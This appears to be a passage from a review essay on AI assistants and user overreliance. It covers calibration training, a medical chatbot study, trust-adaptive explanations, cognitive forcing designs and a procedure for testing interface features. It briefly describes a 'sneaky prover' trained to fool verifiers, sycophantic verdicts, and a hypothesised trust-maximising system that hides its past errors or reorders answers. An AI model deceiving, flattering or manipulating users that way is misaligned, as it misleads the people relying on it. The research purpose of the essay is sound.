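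The sneaky prover is meant to stop the verifier from relying on superficial cues. A verifier trained only on sincere attempts might learn to reward tidy formatting or a firm conclusion, and the helpful prover would then learn to supply them. Once the sneaky prover has exploited such a cue, the verifier can learn to stop relying on it. Keeping the verifier small also matters, because a solution that a weak model can follow is more likely to be one that a hurried person can follow.

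During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. The researchers also asked people to judge solutions in limited time. As training went on, people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's.

Those two trends could come from more persuasive writing as well as from more legible writing. If the helpful prover's solutions are mostly right and the sneaky prover's are wrong, people who simply accept more of everything will judge the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately. Testing whether people catch more of the helpful prover's own mistakes would separate the two explanations. The method also creates, as a by-product, a model that is good at deceiving people, which a company would have to keep out of its products.

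### Where these rewards stop working

Every experiment in this section relied on questions with known answers. Many of the questions on which people want trustworthy advice have no known answer, such as whether to forgive a brother or leave a job. Kalai and colleagues point out that even a factual question can lack a single right answer, as when someone asks about phones but means landlines. In principle, a developer could wait to see how users' decisions turn out and reward the advice based on the results. Band and colleagues considered this but used quiz questions instead, because it is difficult to trace a result in someone's life to a paragraph they once read.

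Flattery is somewhat easier to train against than bad judgement, because a developer can detect it without knowing who is right. The developer can give a model the same dispute twice, described once by each side. If the model sides with the person describing it both times, at least one verdict is flattery or a mistake, and training could penalise the pair. But a model that never takes sides would avoid the penalty, as would one whose verdicts are consistent but wrong.

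Calibration learned on one kind of question also transfers only in part. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the calibration error was 0.03 on familiar questions but 0.21 on unfamiliar ones, where stated confidence differed from accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. When the model gave different answers to the same unfamiliar question on different attempts, its stated confidence in them often added up to more than 100%, although only one could be right. Someone who asked once would see one confident answer and not the conflict. A company could truthfully advertise the 0.03 error even though its customers would mostly ask unfamiliar questions.

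Training can exploit the weaknesses of simulated readers, as it can with the other stand-ins for human judgement in the previous section. Band and colleagues limited this by penalising the assistant for drifting too far from its earlier writing. In *LACIE*, the simulated listener was more easily put off than people were. After training, it accepted 55% of right answers, down from 76%, while human players accepted 81%, down from 84%. That mistake happened to be harmless, but a simulated listener that rejected wrong answers more readily than real users do would leave those users exposed to them. Stating doubt in percentages reduces the risk because percentages are less ambiguous than words.

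The last difficulty is that users may ignore an accurate probability. RLCR gives an honest answer a reward of p², so a guess with a 40% chance of being right still scores 0.16, on the assumption that the label makes it harmless. Suppose an assistant gives 100 such answers about drug doses, each marked 40%. A user who ignores the figure accepts 60 wrong answers, which cause 300 units of harm at the five-to-one rate. If the assistant had declined to answer, the user would have missed 40 right answers and lost 40 units. The players in the trivia game had little information except how sure the answer sounded, and the researchers had screened them for attention. Ordinary users may be less careful, like the people in the medical experiment on hedging, who still agreed with most of the doubtful answers. A developer who can't tell whether users will heed the number could combine the two approaches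 by having the assistant state its confidence when it is above the threshold for the stakes and decline when it is below.

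## Interface designs that change what users check and accept

People can end up with the wrong answer even when an assistant is accurate and words its answers honestly. They may leave out a fact it needs, overlook the right suggestion among several, or ignore a clearly stated doubt. Training the assistant better can't fully prevent this, so designers also try to change what users do, for example by making them wait or showing them the case against an answer.

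### Right answers that never reach the user

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information is lost between a medical chatbot and its user. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache on a night out. They agreed on the best course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and four other doctors listed the possible conditions. The researchers then had 1,298 people in the United Kingdom choose a course of action and name the conditions they had considered. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly web searches or their own knowledge.

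When the models received the full scenario, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one as the people using the models, which means they did so somewhat under half the time. The table shows how often each model named a relevant condition with and without a participant.

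| Model | Given the full scenario | In conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, the models therefore scored about 26 percentage points lower in conversation, and participants' final answers scored at least another 34 points lower.

In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message left out important details. Only seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

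When a model mentioned a relevant condition, it usually mentioned irrelevant ones too. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did little better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. Their lists were also short, which lowered the chance of including a relevant condition.

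In the study, the chatbots alone could name the right condition almost 95% of the time. Summaries such as Eickhoff's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (2026) describe this as getting the right medical answer, but the chatbots alone were right about what to do, which matters more to a patient, only 56.3% of the time. People using them were right about what to do less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

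All three models date from 2024, but a better model would still need the facts about the patient. Eickhoff describes a test in which 21 leading models, given only basic details such as the patient's age, sex and symptoms, failed more than 80% of the time to suggest the right set of possible diagnoses. With examination findings and laboratory results, their accuracy rose above 90%. Doctors interview patients because patients don't know which symptoms matter, and an assistant that asked more questions before answering might help more than one that had more medical knowledge.

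Developers may not notice these failures unless they test with real people. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Its success on a scenario didn't predict how well people did on the same scenario.

### Adapting to the user's trust

An assistant might also adapt to how much the user trusts it. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this with members of the public answering science questions and doctors diagnosing invented patients. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer, learned the correct one, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Most of the experiments used a simulated AI, which let the researchers control its accuracy.

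The results for doctors cover cases where their first diagnosis differed from the AI's. They switched to a wrong AI diagnosis 26% of the time when their trust was high and 8% of the time when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when it was higher. These figures don't prove that trust caused the differences, because the researchers didn't assign trust levels at random. Doctors who trusted the AI more may also have been less sure of their own diagnoses.

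The researchers then had the AI add an explanation supporting its answer when trust was 4 or lower, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. When trust was low, supporting explanations reduced the rejection of right answers by 13–31%, depending on the task, and improved accuracy by 10–19%. When trust was high, counter-explanations reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by 10–23% and improved accuracy by 8–20%. Showing explanations every time worked less well, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate.

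A smaller test, with 30 people in each group, used a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the science questions:

| User's trust | Measure | Ordinary assistant | Adaptive assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Right answers rejected | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Above 8 | Wrong answers accepted | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Below 5 or above 8 | Final answers that were right | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Some of this improvement may not come from adapting to trust. The assistant answered each question ten times and could show a counter-explanation only if at least one attempt reached the other answer. A counter-explanation was therefore a sign that the model's answers were inconsistent, much like a hedge that tracks the model's uncertainty. A fair comparison would show counter-explanations on the same questions to people with moderate trust.

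Making people wait ten seconds before giving a final answer also reduced overreliance when trust was high. When trust was low, the researchers tried to reassure people by displaying "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds, although no extra computation took place, but this didn't work.

An everyday assistant would have to guess how much its user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from earlier interactions, but their best estimate had a correlation of only 0.51 with the trust people reported. High trust can also be justified, so an assistant that is far more accurate than its user could do harm by arguing against its own answers. Explanations that persuade a sceptic to trust a poor assistant remove warranted distrust. A company could also use only the half of the method that raises trust. Srinivasan and Thomason say they don't condone manipulation, and they encourage developers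 to tell users when an assistant is modelling their trust.

### Making people think before they accept an answer

The forced pause is an example of a cognitive forcing function, a design that interrupts people so that they reason about a decision before going ahead. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to fields such as medicine and aviation. For example, a hospital might require doctors to consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

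In the best-known test with AI, from 2021, 199 people tried to reduce the carbohydrates in pictured meals using a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. When the AI misidentified the main source of carbohydrates, people followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they had seen it immediately, compared with 48% in the other three groups. Results for those three designs did not differ clearly, so answering first had no proven advantage over waiting.

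Forcing removed only part of the harm done by bad advice. On the questions the AI got wrong, people identified the right ingredient 8% of the time with immediate advice, 27% with forcing, and 49% with no AI. Overall accuracy was almost the same with forcing (57%) as with immediate advice (56%), so people in the forcing groups must have done slightly worse when the AI was right.

Forcing can still be worthwhile. The averages imply that in 100 questions, it led people to accept about four fewer wrong suggestions and miss about four more right answers. If accepting a wrong suggestion counts as five times as harmful as missing a right answer, as in the first section, forcing prevents about 20 units of harm and adds about 4.

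People rated the forcing designs as more complex. Those who enjoy demanding thinking gained the most from these designs but liked and trusted them less than immediate advice. Across all participants, the differences in liking and trust were small enough to be due to chance.

Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing on longer work with 214 people. Each participant reviewed five plans written by GPT-4o for tasks such as summarising a news article, along with drafts based on those plans. Three of the plans contained a planted error. One group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another considered what would happen if a crucial step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither. The assumptions group had the lowest overreliance, but it was clearly lower than only one other group's, the group that considered changes. None of the three forcing groups differed clearly from the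 group that did neither.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to show that questions about assumptions made people less accurate, with 0.45 times the odds of a correct judgement compared with no forcing. But it ranks the four groups in exactly the reverse of their original order and also reverses which tasks people found harder, which suggests that right and wrong judgements may have been swapped in the analysis. If so, the questions roughly doubled the odds of a correct judgement, and the evidence for forcing is stronger than it appears. Participants rated the combination of both exercises as the most helpful, although it did not clearly reduce errors.

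Extra effort helps only if people spend it on the problem. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people do short writing tasks with an ordinary chatbot and six obstructive versions. One version made people draft their own response before the model replied, and another showed its answer only while they held down four keys at the corners of the keyboard. All six increased workload, time taken and people's sense that the writing was their own. The same obstacle could help or hinder, depending on how the person worked. Feeling more like the author of a text doesn't make it correct, and the experiment didn't test whether people accepted fewer mistakes.

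Users can question an assistant and still rely on it too much. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) studied 77 people whose assistant gave them plausible misinformation. Those who overrelied on it sometimes hesitated and asked follow-up questions before adopting its answer anyway. Those who relied on it less tended to read the task carefully at the start and work more independently after checking the response.

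### How the order of mistakes affects trust

An interface can also influence trust through the order in which it shows good and bad results. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 14 images, each with an AI's verdict, to 364 people. Participants imagined using the AI either to spot military threats or to protect children from harmful images on social media. Most saw the AI raise one false alarm, which was either severe or mild and came first, last or at a random point. The rest saw no mistakes.

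Average trust was 2.72 out of 5 after a severe final mistake and 3.35 after a mild one. In the military setting, a severe final mistake lowered trust by 0.85 points compared with no mistake. The differences in the social media setting could be due to chance. Some participants in that setting who saw an early mistake said their opinion of the AI improved as it got everything else right.

Freel and colleagues hypothesise that a design could exploit this by putting weak answers early and strong ones late, closing with a confident summary, or hiding past errors, and that a system trained to maximise trust might learn to do so without anyone intending it. Such a design would depend on a severe mistake affecting trust differently at the start than at the end, but their list of significant differences doesn't include that comparison. For severe and mild mistakes together, average trust was 3.11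 when the mistake came first and 3.01 when it came last, so reordering alone might have little effect.

The experiment also measured trust only through ratings, which can change more than behaviour does. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) reviewed six studies in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*. In the one study that deliberately exposed people to AI errors, participants' reliance on the AI fell less than their stated trust. A user might therefore complain about an assistant's mistake and still accept its next answer. An error log that is easy to consult would at least help users remember past mistakes.

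### Whether friction drives users away

Companies can object that people use assistants to save time, and may switch to a rival if an assistant makes them wait or answer questions. The careful company would then lose money without making anyone safer. The objection is strongest for tasks such as writing, where interruptions are themselves a nuisance. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that most remedies for overreliance were designed for separate decisions with right and wrong choices, and are less suited to work that requires uninterrupted flow.

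None of the experiments described here measured whether people would abandon a product, so the size of the commercial risk is unknown. Companies can also limit the delay for users. A ten-second pause on each of 100 answers adds almost 17 minutes, but pausing on only the ten most doubtful or dangerous ones adds less than two.

Another option is to make checking easier. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* argues that people choose strategically whether to engage with an explanation, and shows that explanations reduce overreliance in some situations. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations helped only if they made checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. Quoting the source can reduce errors and save users time if it lets them check a claim in five seconds instead of two minutes.

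The commercial pressure may also be weaker where a company could be liable for mistakes. Srinivasan and Thomason note that a company selling an assistant to doctors may worry more about overreliance for this reason. People who choose a free app don't have that protection, and are more likely to notice the delay than the error it prevented.

### A procedure for testing a feature

The following procedure turns the first section's test for reassurance features into an experiment. It works for a pause, a friendly tone or a safety badge.

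1. **Vary the feature and the correctness of the answers independently.** Researchers collect right and wrong answers to the same kinds of questions, and decide at random which ones people see with the feature. The order should also be random, so that a late blunder doesn't distort the results for one version. The participants need to be real people, and in a second stage they should write their own questions, because many of the failures in the medical study began with what people typed.

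2. **Record how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones.** If the feature is optional, like a verification button, the results should include everyone who had it, whether or not they used it. A group without AI shows whether the assistant helps at all. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points in the acceptance of wrong answers, researchers need about 400 judgements of wrong answers for each version, and more if each person makes several. Many of the experiments on reassurance features had far fewer.

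3. **Weight the errors by harm and by how often they occur in real use.** Experiments often make half of the answers wrong, which exaggerates the value of caution. The change in harm per 100 answers is:

   harm of accepting a wrong answer × change in wrong answers accepted + harm of rejecting a right answer × change in right answers rejected

Suppose a pause reduces the acceptance of wrong answers from 60% to 45% and of right answers from 90% to 86%, and accepting a wrong answer again counts as five times as harmful as rejecting a right one. If the assistant is right 80% of the time, then for every 100 answers people accept 3 fewer wrong ones and reject 3.2 more right ones, so harm falls by 15 − 3.2 = 11.8 units. If it is right 95% of the time, the pause prevents 3.75 units of harm but adds 3.8, so it takes people's time without reducing harm overall. It might still be worthwhile on the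 few answers most likely to be wrong.

4. **Repeat the test over time, and change the model along the way.** People may stop reading a warning after a week or learn to click through a question without thinking. Researchers can also check whether trust is warranted by secretly giving some participants a worse model, provided that the task is harmless and they explain the deception afterwards.
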